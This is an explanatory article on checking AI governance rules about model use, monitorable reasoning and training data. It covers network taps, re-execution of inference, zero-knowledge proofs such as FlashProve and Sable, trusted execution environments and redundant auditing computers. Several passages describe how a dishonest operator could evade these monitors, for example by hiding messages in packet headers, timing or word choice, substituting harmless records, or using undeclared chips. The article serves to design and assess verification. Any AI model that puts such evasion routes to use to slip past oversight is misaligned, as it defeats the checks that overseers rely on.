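# Checking what AI is used for, how it reasons and what data it excluded: inspection software and its limits

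## Rules about meaning, and why they are hard to check

In AI governance, verification means establishing whether a party that runs AI systems keeps to the rules it has accepted. The idea is modelled on arms control, where inspectors have spent decades checking what states do with nuclear material. Work on AI verification tends to begin with hardware, because the most capable systems need thousands of specialised chips, which take up buildings and electricity. But some rules concern the meaning of what the chips compute, such as the purpose a model serves, whether people can follow its reasoning, or what kind of data it was trained on. Inspection software is one proposed way to check compliance with these rules using records that their owner wants to keep secret. It ranges from a program that looks up a name in a list to an inspector agent, a language model that reads the records and returns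 a verdict. Most of this technology is still a proposal or a prototype.

### Four claims about one data centre

The operator of a data centre might make four claims about the past month: its chips ran only inference; they served only one model, which a regulator had approved; nobody used that model for a banned purpose; and no banned kind of data went into the model's training.

A language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers, and a program that applies them to text. Training sets the weights by comparing the model's predictions of what comes next in a text with what actually comes next, then adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. This is repeated an enormous number of times. Inference is running the finished model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer. Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A workload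 is one job on the chips, whether a single answer or a stretch of training.

The operator here is the prover, the party whose computing is inspected and who claims to follow the rules. The verifier is the party that wants assurance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that had not gone through formal peer review, takes both terms from computer security.

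A verifier with a faithful record of a workload can settle whether it was inference by rerunning it and checking whether the weights change, since training changes them and inference does not. To confirm that the model was approved, the verifier only has to compare a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights that ran with the fingerprints on the approved list. Two inspectors with the same record will reach the same answer, and neither needs to understand the model's output.

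Suppose the approved model wrote an email telling an accounts clerk that a supplier has changed its bank details. The request may have come from a fraudster or from a company that trains clerks to spot fraud. The chips did the same work in both cases, with the same weights, number of tokens and power draw, so an inspector couldn't distinguish the cases using any meter in the building. The inspector would have to read the request, probably read others from the same account, and then decide whether together they count as fraud under the rule, and a second inspector might decide differently.

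Checking the claim about training data also requires judgement. An inspector can search a training set for one named file and get an exact answer. But if the rule bans a kind of data, such as genetic sequences that would help someone make a pathogen, the inspector has to judge every doubtful item, including passages that describe such sequences in ordinary words. The model may also have been trained two years earlier in another building, in which case this data centre's records for the month won't cover the training.

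### Quantitative and semantic checks

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI), Cankaya distinguishes between quantitative and semantic properties. Quantitative properties include whether a workload was training or inference and how many arithmetic operations it took. Semantic properties are facts about what a computation means or is for. Cankaya's examples are what inference is used for, whether a model is designed to reason in text that people can read, and what kind of data was included in or excluded from training. Cankaya calls comparing a deployed system with an existing whitelist an "unambiguous and deterministic task", but deciding whether a new model belongs on the whitelist, or whether some output is evidence of a banned use,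 requires judgement.

Many rules contain both kinds of check. Cankaya offers five illustrative rules that the United States, China and other governments might agree on. Under the first, developers would keep their models' chains of thought (the text a model writes as working before its answer) monitorable. They would also refrain from building frontier systems that reason in internal numbers instead of text, or at least from giving such systems tools or high-stakes decisions. An engineer can probably tell from a model's code whether it has a channel for unwritten reasoning. But Cankaya's definition of "monitorable" also requires the written reasoning to reflect the model's goals and actions accurately, which is much harder to check.

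The second rule is mostly record-keeping. Developers would report their systems during and after training, and would file cryptographic commitments with an independent body. These are short fingerprints that fix the contents of a record without revealing them. They would cover every saved version of the weights, the training data used between versions, and the surrounding software. The third rule would require every system to be on a whitelist before deployment, including deployment inside the company that built it. Once the list exists, checking it is trivial, but deciding which systems to admit takes judgement. For that decision, Cankaya suggests a standard set of tests that the parties could update.

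The fourth rule is a blacklist of uses, and almost all of it depends on meaning. He suggests banning covert influence campaigns, fraud and ransom, and help with high-risk subjects such as chemical or biological weapons for users who lack clearance. Only the user's clearance can be looked up. The fifth rule, a regular summit on AI safety, needs no inspection of computers.

Cankaya thinks the hardest violation to detect is an approved model running for a banned use, because all its measurable quantities look normal. He argues that a system able to catch this could also catch an unapproved model or a hidden training run, provided it works by re-execution, which means rerunning recorded workloads to check that they give the recorded results. He therefore rejects schemes that track only totals, such as the number of operations in a training run or the share of chip time spent on inference, because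 totals reveal little about compliance with this kind of rule. He wants evidence that identifies each forward pass, a single passage of data through the model. This would be demanding for a working data centre, and Cankaya asks his readers whether he is attempting too much.

Baker and colleagues give three reasons why questioning the prover's public chatbot, though simpler than inspecting its records, is not enough. First, a disinformation operation or a programme of cyberattacks might not use any public product. Second, a dishonest prover might recognise the verifier's questions by their wording or network address and arrange innocent answers. Third, if a model helps with something dangerous, the verifier may be unable to tell from its behaviour alone whether its safeguards were weak from the start or someone removed good ones by further training.

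### What judgement does to the arithmetic

A verifier can check a random sample of records instead of all of them. If a share *p* of the records violates the rule and the sample contains *n* records, the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Cankaya calculates that if one record in a hundred violates the rule, 300 checks have a 95.1 per cent chance of finding a violation. The total number of records hardly matters, which makes sampling attractive for monitoring very large data centres.

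The formula assumes that every check on a bad record detects the violation, which is reasonable when the check compares fingerprints. An inspector that judges meaning will have a detection rate (the share of real violations in the examined records that it flags) below one. At a detection rate of one half, the same 300 checks have about a 78 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. Doubling the sample to 600 restores the original probability, but only if the misses fall at random. A prover who has learnt which disguises the inspector overlooks can use them every time, in which case a bigger sample does not help.

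The inspector can also raise false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of compliant records that it wrongly flags. At a rate of 1 per cent, the 300 checks in the example would yield about three false alarms on average, against one or two real ones. Cankaya expects an international system to screen millions of workloads a day, even with sparse sampling, and 1 per cent of a million is ten thousand false alarms. He warns that an agreement would soon collapse if the verifier treated every technical fault as a deliberate breach. But if the prover can pass off every anomaly as a malfunction, the system deters very little. He proposes testing the system beforehand for its usual errors and agreeing on a procedure of step-by-step disclosure that ends in a finding of either error or malice.

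Semantic inspection has one advantage over a prover who studies its weaknesses. If the prover must keep the records, or be able to reproduce them, the verifier can inspect them again later with better software. A cheating prover would therefore have to deceive future software that it cannot study in advance.

Baker and colleagues do not try to write good rules for inspectors to check, which they call an unsolved problem. They do show how a broad aim might be restated in terms of models, data and code. For example, a limit on military AI could become a limit on the use of weapons data. The restated rule is easier to check because it refers to something in the records. But the inspector must still decide what counts as weapons data, and a model trained without any may still be useful to an army.

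### Where meaning fits among the four subgoals

Baker and colleagues divide the whole task of verification into four subgoals. If all four hold, no large-scale violation can have taken place:

- The prover describes its declared computing truthfully. It really did the training or inference that it reports.
- The declared computing has the properties that the rules require.
- Known data centres do no undeclared work on a large scale.
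- No large undeclared data centre exists, and no equivalent collection of scattered chips.

Semantic properties are among the required properties, which a prover can fail to meet even if it honestly reports what it ran. Baker and colleagues mention one developer who truthfully declares training data that contain prohibited biological sequences, and another who declares a deployment that lacks approval and hopes the verifier will overlook this.

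An inspector agent that judged meaning perfectly would still depend on the other three subgoals, because the records it receives could be clean even when the prover has broken the rules. The prover in the earlier example could submit a record with recipes in place of the fraudulent emails, a kind of substitution that network taps (devices that copy a data centre's traffic) and re-execution should expose. It could also write the emails on chips whose use it never declared, or in a warehouse the verifier doesn't know about, where only outside evidence, such as a whistleblower's, would help.

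A prover who means to cheat will choose the subgoal where detection is least likely, so the regime's overall chance of detecting cheating is roughly the chance at its weakest subgoal. If the inspector agent would catch a banned use 95% of the time, but the verifier would find a hidden data centre only 20% of the time, the regime catches about 20% of cheating. Baker and colleagues caution that small violations spread over several subgoals can add up, and that cheating at the weakest point may be expensive enough to deter a prover. A secret data centre certainly costs more than a misleading prompt, which is a reason to expect that much of the attempted cheating will target the semantic check.

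Another difficulty is that the framework covers only computing that would occupy thousands of high-end chips for several months. Baker and colleagues note that a rule on 90 per cent of a frontier model's training data falls within their scope, while a rule on all of it may not, because a prover could break it with a small amount of computing. Many semantic violations also need little computing. A few pages of instructions for making a pathogen take almost none to generate, and Baker and colleagues concede that a frontier model may be dangerous without mass deployment. This strengthens the case for Cankaya's demand for evidence on every forward pass, since a system that accounts only for bulk chip time has margins of error wide enough to hide such a job.

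### Who would want such checks

Verification is hardest between rival states. Cankaya assumes that the prover and the verifier are each a government colluding with all its domestic companies. The prover wants to break the rules without being detected, and the verifier wants to steal the prover's weights, code and training data. Neither will rely on chips from the other side. However, a state that cheats on an agreement normally still wants to appear to honour it. Cankaya borrows from cryptography the principle that cheating stops being worthwhile once the probability of detection, multiplied by the loss from being caught, exceeds the expected gain. The verifier can therefore tolerate some gaps. The states could inspect each other or use a third party. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's nuclear forces directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency acts as the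 third party in multilateral nuclear verification.

A regulator inspecting a company in its own country is better placed because it can usually compel answers and punish lies. Commercial security hardware or a reputable auditor may be enough for the regulator, though neither would satisfy a hostile government. The company still needs to protect its trade secrets and customers' data. Chip exports fall somewhere between these two cases. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how foreign buyers use American AI chips, it might replace some bans on whole countries with narrower rules, and its companies could sell more.

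Customers want less. A hospital that pays for a particular model may want proof that this model produced its answers. That is a positive claim, so checking it doesn't require a search for hidden data centres. If the hospital wants proof that no one trained a model on its patients' files, that is a negative claim, and the verifier must account for all the computing in which the files could have been used. Few customers could carry out either check themselves, so most will have to trust whoever does.

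A developer may also want to inspect its own systems to learn what its customers or staff are doing with them. The prover and the verifier are then the same company, so most of the measures for keeping secrets from a hostile inspector are unnecessary. Errors of judgement remain a problem, however, and employees who find something their employer would rather not know are still in an awkward position.

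### The position in late 2026

The 2026 arrangements between the US government and AI developers are closest to this last case. In June President Trump ordered a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that officials finished it by the 1 August deadline but would not say whether the public would see it.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on what the administration calls "Super Intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The text, as quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, commits each company to four layers of control. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats. An internal team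 checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the monitoring again, and a committee of independent directors oversees the whole process. The signatories acknowledged that some of this might later become law.

Much of what the companies promise to monitor is semantic, since whether a model is helping with a chemical threat depends on what its output means. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord neither creates a common government-appointed auditor nor prescribes a single way of testing, so an auditor could use inspector agents or do without them. The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as intended, but none of the four layers includes a search for computing that the company has not disclosed. Of the four subgoals, the accord mainly addresses required properties and relies on trust for much of the rest.

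At a meeting with administration officials on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the external auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. A system like the one Cankaya describes, in which a verifier need not trust the prover at all, is much further off. Baker and colleagues expect provers to be able to bypass the technical parts of such a system, both inside the chips and attached to them, until research and testing have made substantial progress.

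## Establishing what actually ran

Inspection software can only check the records it receives. An operator who wanted to hide a fraud in the email about a supplier's bank details could hand over harmless records, such as recipes, instead. Before examining what the email was for, the verifier has to establish that the approved model wrote it in answer to this request, and that the operator has not left out other emails.

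Cankaya proposes to capture evidence first and evaluate it later. Equipment on the data centre's cables would continuously fingerprint all traffic. The verifier would then pick some fingerprints at random, and the prover would have to produce the traffic behind them and show that its declared workloads account for it. The full system is still a design, although some of its parts exist as products or prototypes.

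### One request, from the cable to the challenge

Suppose a customer's request for the email reaches a group of a few hundred AI chips. In Cankaya's design, the group can communicate with the outside only through a monitored cable, which carries both the request and the reply. The reply often leaves one token at a time, and Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate that each token travels with about 200 bytes of formatting. The cable also carries software files, engineers' login sessions and other customers' conversations.

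A network tap copies all of this traffic. The simplest way to copy it is with a splitter, in which two optical fibres share a fused glass core and light that enters one leaves through both. A splitter contains no electronics, so either party can check it for tampering under a microscope. The tap then computes a hash of each group of packets that passes. A hash is the short fingerprint used in a commitment, and altering one character of the email would change it completely. The tap cannot detect where one file ends and the next begins. Cankaya wants the tap's logic to be as simple as possible and fixed in hardware, because a device that runs no software gives an attacker little to exploit.

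The verifier receives only the hashes. The prover may not trust the tap, so it needs to check that nothing else is leaving with them. Another splitter gives the prover an identical copy of the outgoing signal, which the prover compares with hashes it recomputes from its own copy of the traffic. The tap does not add timestamps, because their last digits could carry a hidden message, so both parties record when each hash arrives.

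The traffic stays with the prover, who must keep it or be able to reproduce it exactly. The prover also writes a manifest that labels the traffic. In Cankaya's example, an entry states that all the hashes between two times cover a particular file, and that this file is the answer to a particular numbered request. A manifest can have a public version with only these labels and a private version with the tokens and other evidence. The verifier doesn't have to trust either version, because a later check can compare it with the captured traffic. The labels let the verifier challenge a whole reply. Without them, the verifier would have to challenge stretches of traffic long enough to contain complete files.

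Weeks or years later, the verifier draws the hashes that cover the email. The prover feeds the matching traffic, the manifest entries and the technical settings of the original run into isolated computers inside the data centre. These computers recompute the hashes, reassemble the packets and compare the result with the manifest. They then rerun the declared model on the customer's request to see whether it produces the same email. Inspection software assesses the email for a banned use only after these checks.

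A prover who cannot produce the traffic, or whose traffic doesn't match the hash, fails the challenge outright. This prevents the prover from swapping the email for a recipe afterwards. A rerun that produces a different text is harder to interpret. The prover may have declared the wrong settings, the equipment may be faulty, or the workload may not match the manifest, so Cankaya would have the parties investigate.

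### Other ways out of the building

A prover could also keep the fraudulent email from crossing the cable in a recognisable form. Cankaya and colleagues' tap is meant to make it infeasible to send a hidden workload's results out through the tapped wires, though they point out that it doesn't directly prevent the workload itself. The tap achieves this only if no large part of the outgoing traffic can carry a hidden message.

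Each network packet begins with a header, and a sender can hide a message in header fields that can take almost any value, such as port numbers and initial sequence numbers. The intervals between packets can also encode a message. Cankaya and colleagues propose a "Secure Gateway Device" that removes the timing signal and overwrites these header fields with random numbers. The prover and verifier generate the numbers together so that neither controls them. The proposal relies on rules to cover some other gaps. For example, no one can recompute a chip's temperature or fan speed from the declared workload, so an agreement would have to limit how much of this data may leave. Cankaya and colleagues also accept that incoming requests can contain hidden messages, because customers can write whatever they like.

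The text of a reply can also hide information, since a choice between two synonyms can encode a bit. Re-execution prevents this to the extent that the declared model must reproduce the reply exactly. The verifier therefore has a reason to want exact reruns beyond identifying the model.

Signals can also escape by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks limiting such leaks to kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit per second, a terabyte of model weights would take about 250 years to leak, but a thousand-character email would take eight seconds. A limit that protects well against model theft therefore protects much less against banned uses whose only output is a short text.

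### Why an honest rerun can give a different answer

Computers store most of the numbers in a language model in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds off the rest, so the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100 after rounding, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101 after rounding.

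AI chips add up thousands of products at each step, and how they divide the work depends on the hardware, the software and how many requests they are serving at once. These variations usually change the results only slightly. But when two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a slight change can reverse their order, and Solberg notes in *Sable* (2026) that one changed token alters every token after it. An honest operator's record could then appear false.

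Cankaya proposes recording everything that determines the rounding. The prover would log the type of chip, the exact weights in the numerical format used for serving, how the work was divided among chips, all software versions, and the batch size (the number of requests the chips process together). Only the batch size changes during inference, so the running log could be a single whole number for each forward pass. The prover would also have to avoid operations in which the order of addition depends on which processor finishes first.

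With this information, the isolated computers can repeat the original arithmetic without the same kind of chip, because software can imitate the order in which the chip added and rounded. Cankaya has demonstrated such an emulator on Qwen3 4B, a small open model. The emulator is an unoptimised proof of concept, and how slow it could acceptably be depends mainly on how many records the parties want to rerun. The result supports the claim that floating-point inference is repeatable in principle, but it is much weaker evidence about a frontier model spread over many chips, because the prover would have to log correctly how the work was divided and the emulator would have far more work to repeat.

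Other researchers accept small differences and measure whether they are larger than an honest run would produce. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the tokens in a reply with the predictions of a trusted reference copy of the model. The reference run uses the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices between possible next tokens. An honest reply should then differ from the reference only occasionally, where candidate tokens are nearly tied, while a reply from a different model should differ more often. The comparison takes relatively little compute because the reference model can process all the tokens of the existing reply together instead of generating them one by one. Cankaya considers the method able to detect quantization, which means storing weights with fewer digits to save money, and any other change that affects the numbers at least as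 much.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares a model's internal values instead of its tokens. The prover stores a compact summary of these values, which takes 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full values of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A verifier who has the model can recompute the values and check them against the summary. In the team's own tests, which included different types of chip, the method detected changes to the prompt or numerical precision with no errors.

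These statistical methods suit a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model, but they have two problems when used between rival states. Any tolerance for differing tokens gives the prover some room to hide messages, although Cankaya cites work that greatly lowers estimates of how much could be hidden this way. Separate computers may also get slightly different results when they rerun the same request, which gives the parties grounds for dispute.

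### How many records to check

Rerunning everything would roughly double the computation, so the verifier checks a sample. If a share *p* of the records is false, the probability that *n* independent draws are all genuine is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of catching at least one false record is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, the formula from the previous section.

The verifier usually wants to use it in reverse, to learn what a clean audit rules out. At 95 per cent confidence, the largest share that could still have escaped is the *p* for which (1 − *p*)^*n* equals 0.05. For large samples this comes to almost exactly 3 divided by *n*. A clean audit of 300 records therefore rules out a false share above about 1 per cent, and 3,000 records bring the limit down to about 0.1 per cent. Cankaya gives these figures for several sample sizes:

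| Records checked | False share ruled out at 95% confidence | Chance of catching a 1% false share | Chance of catching a 0.1% false share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 2.95% | 63.4% | 9.5% |
| 300 | above 0.99% | 95.1% | 25.9% |
| 1,000 | above 0.30% | 99.996% | 63.2% |
| 3,000 | above 0.10% | almost 100% | 95.0% |

The calculation holds only if the prover cannot predict which records the verifier will choose, and if a check always exposes a false record. Cankaya's design meets the first condition because the hashes already bind the prover when the challenge arrives. The verifier should also draw from the hashes rather than the manifest, because a draw from the manifest would never select a reply that the prover left out of it. Exact re-execution comes close to meeting the second condition, but an inspector judging purpose does not, as the previous section explained.

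In Cankaya's example, 200,000 chips answer about 17 billion requests a day, and a clean audit of 3,000 requests is compatible with as many as 17 million false records, or 0.1 per cent. Repeating the audit every day helps against a prover who cheats steadily. If one record in 10,000 is false, 3,000 checks have only a 26 per cent chance of catching one on any given day, but after 30 days the chance is above 99.9 per cent. If only one record is false, a day's sample has roughly a one in six million chance of including it. Sampling can therefore make large-scale fraud very risky for the prover, but it offers little protection against one request for instructions to make a pathogen.

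### Proof without a rerun

A rerun requires processing the prover's weights and customer data on computers that the verifier trusts. A zero-knowledge proof would avoid this. It lets the prover use cryptography to show that a statement is true without revealing the secrets that make it true. Here the statement is that a model with specific committed weights produces a specific output from a given input.

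In outline, the prover runs the model and commits to the weights and the intermediate results. The model's definition gives equations that these numbers must satisfy. For example, each output of a layer must equal a particular sum of products. Checking every equation would amount to rerunning the model, so the verifier checks random combinations of them. A false number would make these checks fail with overwhelming probability. Random masking keeps the weights hidden.

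Producing such proofs was historically many orders of magnitude slower than the inference itself, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a report on a meeting of verification researchers. zkLLM, published in 2024, was an early system for language models. According to Cankaya, it took 803 seconds on one graphics processor (GPU) to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens.

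On 2 November 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released FlashProve, a much faster research prototype. It built the system with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with about 400 billion parameters, roughly 17 billion of them active for each token. On one Nvidia H100 GPU, FlashProve handles about 110 tokens per second. The proof for a 1,024-token request is 18.78 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds using 24 threads, or 21 seconds using one. Before the first proof, the prover needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, and that commitment can then be used for roughly 16 million requests.

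Anthropic compared this with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, serving the same model on eight H100s. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time on average and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the baseline was processing prompts, not writing long replies.

This overhead would make it impractical for a provider to prove every answer, but it matters much less if a verifier checks only a sample. At the reported speed, one H100 could produce 3,000 proofs of 1,024 tokens each in less than eight hours. With zkLLM, 3,000 proofs would take one of the older GPUs about four weeks, although each proof would cover twice as many tokens.

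The prototype has several limits that would matter in an inspection. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens and hides the model's weights but not its architecture. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic also warns that the time taken to generate a proof might leak information about the weights. The team used Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is secure, but those proofs don't cover the fast verification program that most people would use. Help Net Security reports that the team does not promise that its paper, the Lean version and the running code all agree.

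### The model in the proof and the model in service

The larger problem is that FlashProve does not prove the computation an ordinary server performs. Proof systems work with whole numbers, so FlashProve replaces the model with an integer version that rounds differently. It also assumes the model always picks its highest-scoring token, but commercial services usually add some randomness.

Solberg, whose company MoonMath.ai develops a competing system called Sable, cites FlashProve's own measurements, in which the integer version's first choice of token differed from the standard 16-bit model's at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of text and 9.4 per cent in another. If differences occurred independently at the lower rate, a reply of 100 tokens would have less than one chance in a thousand of matching at every position. Ticong reports that none of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point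 inference matched the integer model's first choice at every position. An honest provider would produce such a mismatch nearly every time, so the verifier could not treat it as evidence of cheating.

By default, FlashProve checks only the token that follows the text in the window. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply but uses a looser test, which allows tokens other than the model's first choice. The looser test is more compatible with normal serving but gives a dishonest provider more freedom. Solberg adds that a reply cut short would still pass the check as a shorter reply.

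A provider can remove the mismatch by serving the integer model to customers. Solberg takes this approach with Sable, which proves a whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the model stops. Sable took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens from Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. But its integer version of that model chose the same token as the original at only 86.3 per cent of positions, and predicted text somewhat less well. Sable also lacks zero knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 19,000 proofs would disclose the weights, so the current version is for models whose weights are already public.

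In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) proposes a method that leaves normal serving unchanged. The prover would commit to the real floating-point values, then prove that randomly chosen pieces of the computation lie within the expected rounding error. The single-author preprint reports a proof for a model of 0.6 billion parameters in 450 seconds. Song acknowledges that, at the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every reply and still pass. That may be strict enough to catch a provider who routes customers to a cheaper model, but it is far too loose for verifying what an email said. Lowering the threshold from one half to one tenth would multiply the work of proving by about 6.6.

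For now, re-execution is the only one of these approaches that aims to reproduce an arbitrary floating-point reply exactly, so Cankaya treats proofs as the fallback until they mature. He would like to combine the two by running his emulator of floating-point rounding inside a proof, but he calls this an open problem.

The network tap would still be needed even with a perfect proof. Song specifies that the proof shows the prover has a valid record of the computation, not which chips carried it out. The prover also chooses which replies to prove, so a dishonest one could prove only the harmless replies and hide the rest, unless hashes from the network tap showed that they existed.

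### What exists in hardware

Other industries routinely copy and store network traffic. Cankaya mentions the Frankfurt stock exchange, where Deutsche Börse uses 60 devices to tap, timestamp and record trading traffic, and the wiretapping equipment that telephone companies install for the police. But those systems do not have to satisfy two hostile governments at once. Cankaya and colleagues have not yet built their gateway, so its performance can only be calculated. They expect a demonstration version to take a small team of engineers a few months. The closest working device Cankaya knows of is a network switch that researchers at Rice University reprogrammed to remove hidden messages from packet headers and timing. An agreement between states would probably require a device with its logic fixed in hardware, which no one has built yet.

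Amodo Design, an engineering company, has begun to test parts of the system for AI data centres. It has compared how different types of tap affect signal strength, reliability and delay, and is studying whether simple optical splitters still work at the very high speeds of the links between AI servers. The answer will largely decide whether inspectors can quickly add taps inside a cluster, which would help them monitor training, or have to rely on the cables that lead out of it.

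Amodo has also run experiments with memory wipes, which Cankaya describes as early work in progress. The verifier fills a machine's entire memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable positions. A machine that has secretly kept other data must have discarded some of the random data, so it will answer wrongly, or too slowly if it has to fetch the missing pieces from another server. A server can read its own memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a network probe can tell one server's memory from another's. No team of testers has yet tried to run undeclared work on a full prototype and smuggle the results out.

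### Which model, but not why

If all of this worked, the verifier could use the hashes to establish the email's text and roughly when it was sent, and the rerun or proof to confirm that the approved model produced it from the customer's request. That is most of what the verifier needs to check compliance with a rule that permits only whitelisted models. Infobae lists checking such rules among Anthropic's suggested uses for FlashProve, along with letting outside evaluators confirm that the model they tested is the one on sale.

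Establishing what ran is only the first step in checking a rule about fraud, because the rerun would succeed and the proof would be valid whether the request came from a fraudster or from the company that trains clerks.

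## Examining secrets without revealing them

An inspector has to read a customer's private text to tell the fraudster from the company that trains clerks. Other semantic checks need the prover's source code or training data, which a rival government would want. The prover won't hand over any of this, and the verifier has no reason to believe a summary the prover writes.

The proposed solution is to bring the inspection software to the records and let only a short, agreed answer leave. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests a mutually verified data centre for this work, and says this kind of verification is possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. Cankaya proposes a smaller auditing environment inside the prover's own data centre. It would be an isolated set of computers, perhaps only three server racks, and confidential records would never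 leave the building, even in encrypted form. Nobody has built such an environment, and Baker and colleagues say verification still lacks small clusters that both sides can physically secure.

### Three computers and one answer

A single computer that both governments trusted would be simpler, but Cankaya doubts that anyone can make one. Researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the traces of impurity that give silicon its electrical properties, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya therefore uses at least three computers with different suppliers, hardware and software. The prover trusts one, the verifier trusts another and a third party trusts the last. Each has its own air gap, crossed only by a few controlled optical links.

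The verifier first sends in the hashes it has drawn. The link has just a laser at the sending end and a light detector at the other, so it has no equipment for sending anything back, and the prover can watch the fibre for signals going the wrong way. The prover then supplies the records behind the hashes, including the customer's request and the email. Someone also has to supply the inspection program and the question it will answer. Cankaya leaves the choice of program open, but a simple device could check that both parties have signed the code before it runs.

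Splitters copy every input to all three computers. Each computer authenticates the email and reruns the model before the inspection program starts. The rerun needs fast AI chips, which are too complicated to vet, so Cankaya pairs them with a small, simple device that the computer's owner can trust. This device passes the customer's request to the fast chip but withholds the email that the prover says the model wrote, so a tampered chip can't copy it to fake a match. When the chip returns a result, the device compares it with the withheld email.

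Suppose all three computers find no rule violation in the email. They compare answers before anything crosses the air gap, and the agreed answer leaves through equipment that belongs to the prover. This equipment converts the light signal to an electrical one and back, and can send it on at a random moment, which removes any message hidden in the light or the timing. Because the verifier doesn't trust the prover's equipment, another splitter returns a copy of the forwarded signal for the verifier's computer to check. The disclosure could be just the challenged hashes, which the verifier already has, if the result is clean, or it could point to the hashes of the suspicious records if there is a violation.

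If the two computers' answers differ, no answer is released and the parties investigate. The prover's computer can thus block a false accusation, and the verifier's can block a false acquittal. But a prover that expects a guilty verdict might prefer an investigation, and could make its computer give a different answer. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a tolerable fault rate, above which they become suspicious. He leaves open what an investigation would involve, because that is partly a political question.

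Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already use redundant computers that compare results, mainly to survive breakdowns. For protection against sabotage, Cankaya's closest precedent is TrustGuard, in which a small "sentry" chip rechecks a larger processor's work before any output leaves. Its designers wrote a prototype sentry in only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough to make a mathematical proof of its correctness realistic. Another project, SAFER PATH, planned to spread a program over processors from different makers, but its prototype used 30 identical cores on one chip, so it didn't test the most important assumption here, that the computers share no weakness.

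Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider a similar arrangement on the AI chips themselves, with security processors from two rival blocs and a device that locks down if their outputs differ. They point out that both blocs must still trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs, and suggest nesting several enclosures, each made by a different bloc. Cankaya relies on guards and on optical parts simple enough for both sides to inspect. He has not settled how to power the computers safely or which device should feed in the data before the first splitter.

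The auditing environment would need much stricter guarding than the rest of the data centre. A leak of kilobits per second might be tolerable from the prover's ordinary servers. But in the auditing environment, a computer controlled by the verifier handles model weights and customer data, and Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter.

### Letting a chip vouch for the program

Cloud companies already sell a simpler way to process secrets on someone else's machine. A trusted execution environment, or TEE, is a protected area inside a commercial processor. The hardware encrypts the area's memory, so even an administrator with full control of the machine can't read it.

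A TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which program the chip has loaded. The chip hashes the program and signs the hash with a secret key. A certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the attestation also includes a fresh number chosen by the requester, so the operator can't reuse an old attestation. A verifier who has reviewed the inspection program can compare its hash with the one in the attestation. The prover can then encrypt the emails so that only this program can read them.

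The attestation identifies the program but doesn't show that the program judges fraud correctly. It can also miss things that change the program's behaviour. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) cites an audit of WhatsApp's private AI system in which the security company Trail of Bits repeatedly traced weaknesses to settings that the measurement left out. An attestation also doesn't reveal whether a second, unmonitored program is running in another protected area of the same machine.

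Between states, the harder problem is trusting the manufacturer. Anyone who holds its signing keys, or can certify new ones, could in principle produce a valid report for any program without having the chip. Gloria Z thinks rival states would probably not agree to rely solely on manufacturers from one country. The prover would also have the chips in its own building, and Schneier (2025) reported in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that an attack using physical access had defeated the latest protections from all three chipmakers.

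A company and its auditor, by contrast, seldom have reason to think that the chipmaker is conspiring with one of them, and cameras and locked cages can deter a dishonest technician. Apple, Google and WhatsApp have already built private AI services on TEEs. Gloria Z hopes that governments can reuse what such companies develop, because customers are already paying for it. But she concedes that a company gains little by defending its product against the most capable states. Aarne and Petrie add that chipmakers rush products to market and design their security for lower stakes.

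### An audit inside an enclave

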